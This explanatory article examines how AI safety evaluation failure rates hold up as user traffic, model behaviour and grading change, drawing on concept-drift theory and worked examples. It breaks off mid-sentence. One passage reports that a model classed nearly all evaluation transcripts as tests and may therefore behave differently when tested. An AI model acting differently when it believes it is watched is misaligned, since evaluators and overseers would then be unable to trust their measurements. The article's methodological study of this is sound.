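# How far safety evaluations stay valid as user traffic changes

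## What a safety evaluation measures and what can change afterwards

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something that its developer or an outside evaluator counts as a failure, such as helping with a cyberattack, producing sexual content that the developer forbids, or misleading a user about which tools it used. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that write a reply to a text prompt. Their developers publish results in system cards, the safety documents released with a new model.

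Developers run many of these tests before release, on prompts that they wrote or collected earlier. But readers of a system card want to know how the system will behave on its traffic, the prompts and conversations that users send after release. Traffic changes with school terms, news events and new product features. How far an evaluation stays valid through such changes depends on what the evaluators measured and what they claim it shows.

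### The failure rate as an estimate

An evaluator takes a sample of prompts, the system answers each one, and a grader marks each answer as a failure or not. The grader may be a person, but more often it is another language model, called a judge, that works from written instructions. The result is the share of answers marked as failures.

Let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on prompt x. It is a chance because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. For a window of time W, such as a week, the failure rate R(W) is the share of conversations in which the system fails. Apart from luck, it equals an average:

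R(W) = the average of f(x) over all prompts x that arrive during W

R(W) counts a prompt every time it arrives. It therefore depends on which prompts arrive, and how often, as well as on how the system handles each one. The traffic can change without the system's handling changing, and the reverse is also possible.

Nobody grades every conversation, so evaluators estimate R(W) from a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If a share r of n independent prompts ends in failure, the standard error (roughly, how far the estimate typically lies from the population's true rate) is √(r(1 − r)/n). A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of r. If the evaluation were repeated many times with new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

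Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Benchmarks contain groups of paraphrased prompts, and one user may send nearly the same request twenty times. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was three times as large after accounting for this grouping. Sampling more answers to each prompt reduces the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from a narrow choice of prompts.

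A failure rate also depends on whether prompts or answers are counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported problem responses on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the failure rate per answer can't be calculated from the published numbers because Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt.

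When a test finds no failures, the simple formula breaks down and gives a standard error of zero, so Kaur uses an exact bound instead. Zero failures on 520 independent prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the failure is. A system that fails on 1% of prompts would get through all 520 without a failure only 0.5% of the time, so passing is strong evidence against a rate that high. A system that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass 94.9% of the time. To bring the chance of passing below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for the 1% rate and 29,956 for the one-in-10,000 rate. Kaur argues from this that public benchmarks are large enough for common failures and far too small for rare ones. The mathematics is standard and the failure rates are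 assumptions rather than measurements, but the gap is so wide that more accurate rates would hardly change the conclusion.

### A running example

Failures in ordinary use are often rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that graders would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol as violating the company's harassment policy. The forecast for sexual content was about 70 in 100,000.

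Suppose, on a similar scale, that traffic contains two kinds of conversation. Ordinary ones fail once in 100,000. Sensitive ones, say about self-harm or weapons, fail 200 times in 100,000. In a week when 5% of the traffic is sensitive, the failure rate per 100,000 conversations is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.95

Later the sensitive share rises to 10%:

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 200 = 20.9

The rate has nearly doubled, and the system has not changed. It handles every single prompt exactly as before.

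A confidence interval does not account for this. A random sample of a million conversations from the earlier week would contain about 110 failures and yield an interval of roughly 8.9 to 13.0 per 100,000. The later rate lies far outside it. The interval reflects only the sampling error within one week's traffic, and a larger sample from that week would only narrow it around 10.95.

### Four reasons why a result may not describe later use

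Drift, meaning a change in the traffic, is one of four reasons a measured rate can disagree with an earlier one. The others are that the test prompts never resembled the traffic, that the system's behaviour changed, and that the grading changed.

Evaluators often choose unrepresentative prompts deliberately. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic". In the running example, a test made only of sensitive prompts would give a failure rate of 200 per 100,000, eighteen times the rate in the traffic. Such a test is good for finding faults and comparing models, but it is not meant to estimate R(W).

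Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. Part of that gap comes from the breadth of ordinary use, since questions about recipes and spreadsheets resemble few other texts. Still, the result means that a score on these benchmarks cannot be read as a failure rate for everyday traffic.

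The comparison leaves open whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and a set of attack prompts could differ greatly from that while closely matching what hostile users send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this. The missing data matters because a small part of the traffic can produce most of the failures. In the running example, sensitive conversations account for 10 of the 10.95 failures.

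Test prompts can also differ from traffic in ways that change the system's answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, relying largely on cues such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, so its answers to test prompts may not match those it would give to the same prompts from users.

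The second reason is drift, a change over time in the probability distribution that generates the traffic. Researchers define it either for single moments or for time windows. Drift changes which prompts arrive but does not change f. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and seasonal habits among its causes.

A behaviour change alters f itself, so the system fails more or less often on the same prompt. A developer may put a new model behind an old product name, sometimes without announcing it, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). OpenAI cautions that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch.

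Changes in a model's behaviour are hard to separate from drift in user traffic, even with full access to the logs. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Strong drift could explain this variation, but so could the system prompt updates and other adjustments that OpenAI made during the same periods.

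Changing how answers are graded can change a safety evaluation's result, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had one judge model grade them under 12 differently worded instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where reasonable people disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording was right.

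*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) has human labels for 1,040 responses by two Llama models to an automated attack. Eight evaluators put the attack's success rate between 1.9% and 7.7%. They all agreed on 928 of the responses, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that humans had identified, so the evaluators disagreed on most of the cases that count towards the success rate. The rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

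Switching to a newer or larger judge model does not reliably improve the measurement either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested successive sizes of one family of judge models and successive releases of another, and found a robust improvement at only one of those steps. Developers also revise what they count. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories and reported that changes to its measurement pipeline had made it infeasible to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly.

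These causes can have similar effects on the measured rate. In the running example, each of the last three rows below shows a single change that roughly doubles it.

| What changes | Sensitive share of traffic | Failures per 100,000 sensitive conversations | Harmless answers wrongly marked, per 100,000 | Measured rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 200 | 0 | 10.95 |
| Traffic | 10% | 200 | 0 | 20.9 |
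| Behaviour | 5% | 399 | 0 | 20.9 |
| Grading | 5% | 200 | 10 | 20.95 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which of the three happened. Running the old prompts through the current system and scoring the answers with the old grader would show whether behaviour changed. To check for a change in grading, the old answers could be regraded with the current grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to do this regrading continuously, in which the current judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of items that humans have already labelled. Since the items never change, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the human ones. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

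Drift can cause grading errors as well as be mistaken for them. *PromptOps* (2026) describes judges that stay exactly the same but lose agreement with human graders because the conversations they grade have changed. A fixed set of old items cannot reveal this, because the judge would still score those items as well as before while misgrading the new conversations. Evaluators would then wrongly attribute the resulting alarm to the system.

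### Three claims that an evaluation may have to support

Whether changes after a safety evaluation matter depends on the claim the evaluation is used to support. In an example from *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), an AI system solves olympiad mathematics problems, but the claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra needs separate support. When a safety evaluation is relied on over time, three claims need to be distinguished.

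The most modest claim is about the period the evaluators tested, for example "last week the system failed in about 11 of 100,000 conversations." A random sample of that week's traffic and a sound grader are enough to support it. Even this claim can be misread. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs wider uncertainty intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Neither measures performance at a later date.

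A stronger claim predicts the average over a later window, such as "next month the system will fail in about 11 of 100,000 conversations." OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns is one example. Such a claim needs an assumption that links the later traffic to the traffic that was tested, and Kaur explains why. Suppose a test finds no failures on prompts from a distribution Q, while users send prompts from a distribution P. All the failures might lie in a region of prompts that is almost absent from Q but makes up nearly all of P. The clean result then limits the failure rate on Q but not on P. Kaur is discussing benchmarks, but the argument also applies when Q is last month's traffic and P is next month's.

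The most demanding claim covers every moment of a later window, such as "at no time next month will the rate exceed 20 in 100,000." Even a correct average cannot establish this. Suppose traffic is equal on each day of a 30-day month, and 4% of conversations are sensitive on 29 days but 34% are on one day, after alarming news. The monthly share is still 5% and the monthly failure rate is still 10.95 per 100,000. The daily rate is 8.96 on the 29 quiet days and 68.66 on the other day, more than three times the claimed limit.

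## Drift defined by points in time

Machine learning researchers call drift in data streams "concept drift", and most define it by comparing points in time. They treat a stream as a series of observations X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each with its own probability distribution D_i. Drift means that D_i ≠ D_j for at least one pair of observations. Recent papers still start from this definition, including *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) and *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026).

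Drift here means a change in the distribution of prompts between two points in time. A recipe question at 9:00 and a tax question at 9:01 are no sign of drift if each was as likely at 9:00 as at 9:01.

### Two logs of the same traffic

Suppose that users send 80% of their conversations during the day, and 4% of those are sensitive. They send the other 20% between midnight and 6 a.m., and 9% of those are sensitive. This pattern repeats every day. Overall, 5% of the traffic is sensitive and the failure rate is 10.95 per 100,000, as in the running example.

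Under this definition, whether there is drift can depend on when conversations are logged. Suppose two engineers log the same traffic over the same month. The first logs one conversation at noon each day, so every entry comes from the daytime distribution, all the D_i are equal, and there is no drift. The second logs one conversation every hour, so there is drift, because the entries from noon and 2 a.m. have different distributions.

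Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, attribute this problem to the definition, which describes a sample and not the process behind it. A change in sampling frequency can therefore make drift appear or vanish. A developer who tested only noon conversations could truthfully report no drift and 8.96 failures per 100,000, while the rate at night was 18.91. The hourly log would, on average, overstate the failure rate as 11.45 instead of 10.95, because it takes a quarter of its entries from the six night hours, when users send only a fifth of the traffic.

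### The drift process

The repair goes back to Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*. The 2023 survey gives a simpler version, which takes four steps:

1. Give every moment t its own distribution D_t over prompts, whether or not anyone logged a prompt at that moment.
2. Give the arrival times a distribution P_T. For any stretch of time W, P_T(W) is the probability that a randomly chosen conversation arrives during W.
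3. Combine the two. To generate a conversation, draw an arrival time T from P_T, then draw a prompt X from D_T. This fixes the joint distribution of prompt and time. The probability that the prompt belongs to some set A and arrives during W is the integral of D_t(A) over W, weighted by P_T.
4. Draw two arrival times S and T independently from P_T. The traffic has drift if P(D_S ≠ D_T) > 0.

The pair (P_T, D_t) is the drift process. Some later work, such as *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025), calls it a distribution process. The only technical condition is that D_t(A) varies with t regularly enough for the integral in step 3 to exist.

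In the example, the probability that one of two random arrival times falls in the day and the other at night is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is above zero, so the traffic drifts, regardless of what was logged. The 0.32 measures how often the distributions at two random times differ but not by how much, so it would be the same whether the sensitive share at night were 4.1% or 90%.

This drift still cannot be detected from the noon log. Formally, the log is a sample from a different drift process, which has the same D_t but whose P_T puts all its probability at noon, so that process has no drift. The repaired definition still depends on timing, but it states the timing explicitly, so a reader can check it. For a claim about what users encounter, P_T has to describe when users write, not when engineers sample.

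Step 4 requires a positive probability that two times have different distributions, rather than just the existence of such a pair, because there may be moments when no prompts arrive. Suppose the service closes for an hour of maintenance. D_t could be any distribution during that hour, but P_T gives the hour probability zero, so there are no prompts and no failures. The same holds for a single instant in continuous time. Hinder and colleagues call a difference that occurs only at such times an artefact of the formal model. If every moment has some traffic, for example when time is counted in whole days, the simpler wording, "some D_t differs from some D_s", is equivalent.

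A short or rare change in traffic still counts as drift unless its probability is zero. Suppose traffic is constant except for a ten-minute burst in which attackers send one in every 10,000 of the month's conversations. The probability that exactly one of two random arrival times falls in the burst is about 0.0002, which is above zero, so this is drift. Such a burst can also matter in practice. Out of a million conversations, 100 come from the burst, and if the system fails on a tenth of them, they add 10 failures to the roughly 110 from everybody else.

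### Drift as dependence between prompt and time

Hinder and colleagues proved in 2019 that a drift process has drift exactly when the prompt X and its arrival time T are statistically dependent, so that knowing one gives information about the other. The table shows this for 100,000 conversations from the day-and-night example. The columns headed "if independent" keep the same totals but spread sensitive conversations evenly over the traffic.

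| Arrival time | All conversations | Sensitive | Sensitive, if independent | Ordinary | Ordinary, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 76,800 | 76,000 |
| Night | 20,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 18,200 | 19,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |

Night-time brings 1,800 sensitive conversations where independence would give 1,000. Time and type are dependent, so there is drift.

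The proof is short. Without drift, almost every D_t equals one fixed distribution P_X. The probability that a prompt belongs to A and arrives during W is then P_X(A) × P_T(W), which is the definition of independence. Conversely, if the joint distribution always splits into such a product, the arrival time carries no information about the prompt, so D_t must equal P_X at all times except a set with probability zero. (The 2019 theorem is about a technical variant, "proper drift", but for text prompts the two notions coincide.)

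The theorem is useful because nobody observes D_t. A service receives at most a few prompts at any one moment. But it has many prompts with timestamps, and statistical tests can check whether the prompts and timestamps are dependent.

Such a test can only find differences in the features it examines. Even if the night rows had shown exactly 1,000 sensitive conversations, the traffic might still have drifted, for instance because questions about weapons replaced questions about self-harm after midnight. A table with two categories would not show that change, though it might affect the failure rate.

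### Consecutive steps and lasting changes

In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) compare consecutive time steps instead of all pairs of times. They define drift as P_t ≠ P_{t+1}, though they note that some researchers prefer a distribution process. When time comes in steps and every step has traffic, this definition agrees with the all-pairs definition on whether a period contains any drift, because if no single step changes the distribution, it stays the same throughout. The consecutive definition also identifies the step at which a change happened. However, it depends on the choice of step, and it has no direct counterpart in continuous time, where there is no next moment.

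A stricter definition also requires the new distribution to last. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) take this requirement from a 2021 paper by Song and colleagues, in which successive drifts must be more than one time point apart to separate drift from outliers and noise. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) reports that process mining similarly treats a momentary change as an outlier, and that its methods usually look only for permanent changes. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) instead keep the broad definition, under which any two times with different distributions show drift, and add a minimum duration φ for which a distribution must hold before it counts as stable. They leave φ open because suitable values differ between fields.

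How these versions behave depends on the pattern of change, and researchers usually distinguish four:

- In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at once, for example when a developer releases a feature that brings in a new kind of request.
- In gradual drift, two fixed distributions coexist for a while and their shares shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) stresses that neither of the two changes during the transition. Users moving from an old app to a new one could produce this pattern.
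- In incremental drift, the distribution itself moves through intermediate forms, with a slight change at every time step in the wording of *CaDrift* (2026). Prompts that get a little longer each week are an example.
- In recurring drift, an old distribution comes back, as with school terms or weekends.

| Pattern | Drift process | Consecutive steps | With the persistence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
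| Abrupt | Drift | One change, at the switch | Drift, if the new distribution lasts at least two steps |
| Gradual | Drift | A change at every step while the shares move | Fails during the transition, if read literally |
| Incremental | Drift | A change at every step | Fails, if read literally |
| Recurring | Drift | A change at each departure and each return | Drift, if each phase lasts at least two steps |
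| One-day spike | Drift | Two changes, one day apart | No drift in daily steps, drift in hourly steps |

In principle, the consecutive version covers all the patterns, but it is hard to use when change is slow. If the sensitive share rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 500 steps, each step adds 0.01 percentage points. To detect a change that small at two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 38 million conversations from each of the two steps being compared. A few thousand conversations from each end of the period would clearly show the total rise.

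A comparison over a fixed gap, such as between t and t + w, can miss recurring change. With a gap of exactly one week, an evaluator compares Monday with Monday and misses the weekly cycle. Webb and colleagues offer two measures that together distinguish no change from change that reversed. Drift magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period, while path length adds up all the small movements in between. If the sensitive share of traffic goes from 5% to 10% and back, and distance is measured as the difference in that share, the magnitude is zero and the path length is 10 percentage points.

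The persistence requirement works least well. Taken literally, it excludes steady incremental drift, in which changes occur at every step. Song and colleagues presumably had in mind jumps between stable states, and Webb and colleagues observe that definitions of drift types often implicitly assume stable periods around each change. The requirement also has the same flaw as the sample-based definition. In the earlier example of a month with one day of alarming news, an evaluator who counts in days finds no drift, while one who counts in hours does, because the spike then lasts 24 steps.

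A claim that covers every moment of a month must include the day of the spike, because that day's failures reach users whether or not the new traffic lasts. There are reasons to count only lasting changes as drift, but they concern retraining and detection. A developer who retrains a model after every brief disturbance may make it worse for the ordinary traffic that follows, and Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that a distribution may be undetectable even in theory if it produces few samples.

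The difference between gradual and incremental drift disappears in the running example, because any traffic made of two fixed kinds of conversation is a mixture of them. In more varied traffic, the difference affects what an evaluator can infer. During gradual drift, the failure rate is always a weighted average of the rates before and after the drift, provided the system's handling of each prompt doesn't change. Testing both ends therefore bounds the failure rate in between. Incremental drift gives no such bound, because the traffic can pass through kinds of prompts that neither end contains, and the system may fail on those more often.

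### Changes in prompts and changes in outcomes

Much of this research is about classifiers, so it deals with pairs of an input X and a correct label Y. Researchers call a change in the distribution of inputs, D_t(X), virtual drift, and a change in how labels depend on inputs, D_t(Y | X), real drift. Terminology varies, and Bayram and colleagues found "concept shift" used both for a change in D_t(Y | X) and for any sudden change.

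In a safety evaluation, Y can record whether the system's answer was a failure. A change in D_t(X) then means the traffic has drifted, while a change in D_t(Y | X) points to a change in the system's behaviour or in the grading.

The independence theorem extends to the distinction between virtual and real drift. Virtual drift is dependence between X and T, and real drift is dependence between Y and T among conversations with the same X. The day-and-night example has only virtual drift. Failures are about twice as common at night, so Y depends on T. But each type of conversation fails at the same rate at any hour, so Y doesn't depend on T among conversations of the same type.

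The separation holds only if X contains everything that affects the answer. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the severity of illness in the population changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as before. Someone without data on severity could not tell this from a real change in the treatment's effect.

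The same problem can arise with chat logs. Suppose an evaluator records only the last message of each conversation, but the model reads the whole conversation. A question about doses leads to a failure 1% of the time after harmless small talk and 5% of the time after talk of a crisis. If crisis conversations grow from 10% to 50% of the conversations ending in this question, its failure rate rises from 1.4% to 3%. The evaluator would see the same prompt failing about twice as often and wrongly suspect that the model had changed.

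Input drift can also distort the measures used to judge a classifier. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy, precision and the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of true cases found) all change when the balance of classes changes, even if the classifier stays the same. For example, if a judge model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 48% of its flags are correct when 1% of answers are failures, but only 8% are correct when 0.1% of answers are failures.

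Drift can also leave the failure rate unchanged. If spreadsheet questions replace recipe questions and the system fails on each kind once in 100,000 prompts, R(W) stays the same even though the prompts have changed completely. Hinder and colleagues built an artificial data set of this sort, in which the data moved without crossing the classifier's decision boundary, so methods that monitored only the error rate did not detect the drift.

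### When one message influences the next

Real users' conversations depend on what happened in earlier ones. Someone who gets a refusal rephrases the request, and an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again. The analysis so far leaves this out because it treats conversations as independent draws.

*A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes such sequences as stochastic processes, which have one random value X_t at each time. A single run of the process, such as all the messages from one attacker, is called a path. The process is stationary if X_t has the same distribution at every time. The paper shows when drift is equivalent to a lack of stationarity.

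Defining drift by points in time is right for many independent paths. Suppose many users' messages follow the same process, and an evaluator keeps one message from each user, sent at a randomly chosen time. Hinder and colleagues prove that these messages are independent and form a sample from a drift process. That process has no drift exactly when the original one is stationary, ignoring times of zero probability. (The printed theorem omits the "no", but its proof makes the meaning clear.) An evaluator can therefore avoid the dependence within each user's messages by sampling one message per user. The users must still be independent of each other, which they are not when a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, spreads through a forum and hundreds of them try it on the same evening.

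Collecting more data from a single path does not solve the problem, because the average over a window converges to the average along that path, which may differ from the average over all the paths the process could have produced. Hinder and colleagues describe an "uncertainty principle" in which a narrow window holds little information because neighbouring messages depend on each other, and a wide one mixes in traffic from other distributions.

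Their simplest counterexample is a process with two possible values that switches from one to the other exactly once, at a random time. For example, half of a group of attackers might begin with harmless messages and switch to attacks, while the other half do the reverse, with the switch equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. At any given time half of all messages are attacks, so the process is stationary even though every attacker changes behaviour completely. If 90% of them begin with harmless messages instead, the share of attacks rises steadily from 10% to 90%, so the overall distribution changes at every moment even though each attacker still switches only once.

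The paper's notion of stationarity is arguably weak, because it considers only one time at a time. The usual definition, which the 2019 paper uses, also requires the joint distribution of several observations to stay the same when all of them shift in time. The two-value example is stationary under this definition too. When half the attackers start each way, the probability that two messages from one attacker differ in type depends only on the gap between them. The paper also gives an example in which the rule for labelling data is redrawn at random after every N steps. That example does not meet the usual definition, since two neighbouring observations share a rule at some times and not at others.

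Applying the definition of drift to each path separately does not work either. Hinder and colleagues prove that a path is free of drift in this sense only if it is practically constant, so any user who sends two different messages would count as drifting. They suggest looking for unexpected change instead, and call its absence consistency. A path is consistent under a family of models, such as all steady trends and regular cycles, if splitting the path into periods and fitting a separate model to each gives no better fit than the best single model for the whole path. A user who asks about homework every weekday evening is consistent under a family that includes weekly cycles, but not under one without cycles.

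Their experiments, all on artificial signals, support the distinction. On single paths from the two-value process, a standard change-point detector located the switch to within two samples every time, whether or not the process was stationary. When they sampled one observation per path instead, the detector raised an alarm only for the non-stationary version, as the theorem predicts. An evaluator who samples one message from each of many users can therefore see whether the traffic as a whole has changed, but it can look steady while every attacker changes tactics. Following individual attackers reveals those changes but gives no failure rate for the traffic. Hinder and colleagues leave open how to define a drift process with dependent observations, which would cover both cases.

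## Drift defined by windows of time, and how the two definitions compare

A log holds only a few conversations for any one moment, so evaluators and monitoring software pool conversations over a window of time, such as an hour, a day or a week. Under the window-based definition, each window W has its own distribution D_W, and drift means that these distributions differ.

### From instants to intervals

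Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, write P_t for the distribution at time t and P_[t,u] for the distribution over the period from t to u. Drift between two instants means P_t ≠ P_u, and drift between two periods means P_[t,u] ≠ P_[v,w]. They work with periods because large samples are needed and because comparisons over periods of different lengths reveal different changes.

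Webb and colleagues measure how far apart two periods are with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(z) − Q(z)| over all possible values z. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If traffic contains only ordinary and sensitive conversations, the distance is the difference between the sensitive shares, so periods with 5% and 10% sensitive conversations are 0.05 apart. They prove that adding features to the comparison never shrinks the distance, and they warn that it tends to be near its maximum of 1 for data with many features. Full prompts are an extreme case because nearly every long prompt is unique, so logs from two weeks would have almost no text in common even if their distributions were the same. Evaluators therefore have to sort prompts into categories before the distance is of much use.

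Developers already report usage by time window. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of users active in a given week.

The interval notation lets us compare any two periods, but it has no rule for how the distribution of a week relates to those of its seven days. *An Algorithm-Centered Approach To Model Streaming Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) supplies such rules and builds a complete model of traffic from windows alone.

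### Windowed distribution systems

The model first settles which stretches of time can serve as windows. A window may be any set of times, so "all the weekends in May" qualifies as well as "May". Hinder and colleagues collect the windows in a set 𝒲 and the null windows in a set 𝒩. Roughly, a window is a stretch that would yield as much data as anyone wanted if logging became ever denser, and a null window is a stretch that yields nothing, like the hour of maintenance in the earlier example. Any part of a null window is null, and so is any sequence of null windows taken together. The pair (𝒲, 𝒩) is a window system if it meets four conditions:

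1. If two windows do not overlap, their union is a window. Monday and Tuesday together are one.
2. No set belongs to both 𝒲 and 𝒩, and 𝒲 ∪ 𝒩 is a semi-ring. This means that the overlap of two members is again a member, and that whatever remains of one member after removing another splits into finitely many members.
3. Inside any window, people can build every set of times that the model recognises by combining windows and null windows. The windows are therefore as fine as the model's clock.
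4. If a set of times overlaps every window only in a null window, the set is null itself. No traffic hides outside the windows.

A windowed distribution system adds a distribution D_W for each window W, under three more conditions:

1. If W₁ and W₂ differ only by a null window, then D_W₁ = D_W₂.
2. If windows W₁ ⊂ W₂ ⊂ W₃ … grow until they fill W, their distributions approach D_W.
3. For any non-overlapping windows W₁, …, W_n there are positive weights λ₁, …, λ_n such that, for every selection I of these windows, the distribution of their union is (Σ λ_i D_Wi) / (Σ λ_i), with both sums running over I.

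The system is constant if all the D_W are equal. Otherwise there is drift.

The last condition, the mixing rule, is the most important. Under this rule, pooling two logs gives a weighted average of the two, and the same weights must apply to every selection. For example, Monday's weight relative to Tuesday's cannot depend on whether Wednesday is in the pool. Traffic volumes are the obvious weights, but the definition requires only that suitable weights exist.

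The mixing rule holds for the share of messages that OpenAI publishes, because the figure for two weeks is an average of the two weekly figures, but it does not hold for the share of users. Suppose the same 1,000 people use a service in both weeks, and one of them shows signs of an emergency in the first week and a different one in the second. The rate is 0.1% in each week but 0.2% over the two weeks, which cannot be an average of the weekly rates. Rates per active user can therefore rise with the length of the window even when traffic is perfectly steady, so anyone who compares a weekly figure with a monthly one may report drift that did not occur.

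### Weekdays and weekends

Suppose 5% of conversations are sensitive on weekdays and 10% at weekends, and every day brings the same number of conversations. The failure rates from the running example are then 10.95 per 100,000 on weekdays and 20.9 at weekends. Over a full week the sensitive share is

(5 × 5% + 2 × 10%) / 7 = 6.43%

and the failure rate is 13.79 per 100,000. Any seven days in a row contain five weekdays and two weekend days, whichever day they start on. An evaluator who compares weeks finds 6.43% every time and concludes that nothing changes, while one who compares days sees a jump every Saturday and a drop every Monday. By the time-point definition the traffic drifts, since weekdays and weekends have different distributions.

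The table shows the range of results for windows made of consecutive whole days.

| Length of window | Lowest sensitive share | Highest sensitive share | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 10% | 10.95 to 20.9 |
| 3 days | 5% | 8.33% | 10.95 to 17.58 |
| 7 days | 6.43% | 6.43% | 13.79 |
| 10 days | 6% | 7% | 12.94 to 14.93 |
| 30 days | 6.33% | 6.67% | 13.60 to 14.27 |

Drift does not always decrease as windows get longer. Ten-day windows vary because they can contain two, three or four weekend days, while every seven-day window contains exactly two. The last row matters for monthly reports because a 30-day month has ten weekend days if it starts on a Saturday and eight if it starts on a Monday. That difference alone makes the failure rate 5% higher in the month that starts on a Saturday.

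Hinder and colleagues gave the general form of this example in 2019. Their data come from a normal distribution whose mean follows a sine wave, so any window that covers a whole number of cycles has the same average.

Real chatbot traffic has a weekly cycle of this kind. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It’s About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, so regularly that they could tell weekdays from weekends by these two topics alone. They published the ranking of topics but not their shares, so the size of the swing is unknown. Programming and games are also very different topics from self-harm or weapons, and the 5% and 10% above are only an illustration.

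Assuming equal volume every day is also a simplification. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes daily and weekly cycles in request volume that persisted through a year of logs. If each weekend day brought half as many conversations as a weekday, the week's sensitive share would be (5 × 5% + 2 × ½ × 10%) / 6 = 5.83%, and the failure rate would be 12.61 per 100,000.

An evaluator's sampling method can override these weights without anyone noticing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues drew about 144,000 conversations a day, with little variation. This suited their purpose of comparing days and hours. But pooling such a sample without reweighting each day by its traffic would give quiet days too much weight, as the hourly log did with the night, and yield 6.43% instead of 5.83%.

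Changes in volume can also make weeks differ when the sensitive share on each day of the week stays the same. Suppose that share is always 5% on weekdays and 10% on weekend days. A service begins with equal traffic on all days, then gains office workers until each weekend day carries half the traffic of a weekday. The weekly share falls from 6.43% to 5.83%, although comparing Mondays with Mondays, or Sundays with Sundays, would show no change.

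A weekly cycle in the failure rate may come from the system rather than the prompts. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that providers manage heavy load with measures that can lower the quality of answers. If so, the system would handle the same prompt differently over the working week, and an evaluator could easily mistake this change in behaviour for drift.

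### From time points to windows and back

Hinder and colleagues prove that the two models describe the same situations whenever there is drift, under conditions that chat logs mostly meet.

One direction is straightforward. Start from a drift process (P_T, D_t). Every set of times with positive probability becomes a window, every set with probability zero becomes a null window, and each window receives its window mean distribution:

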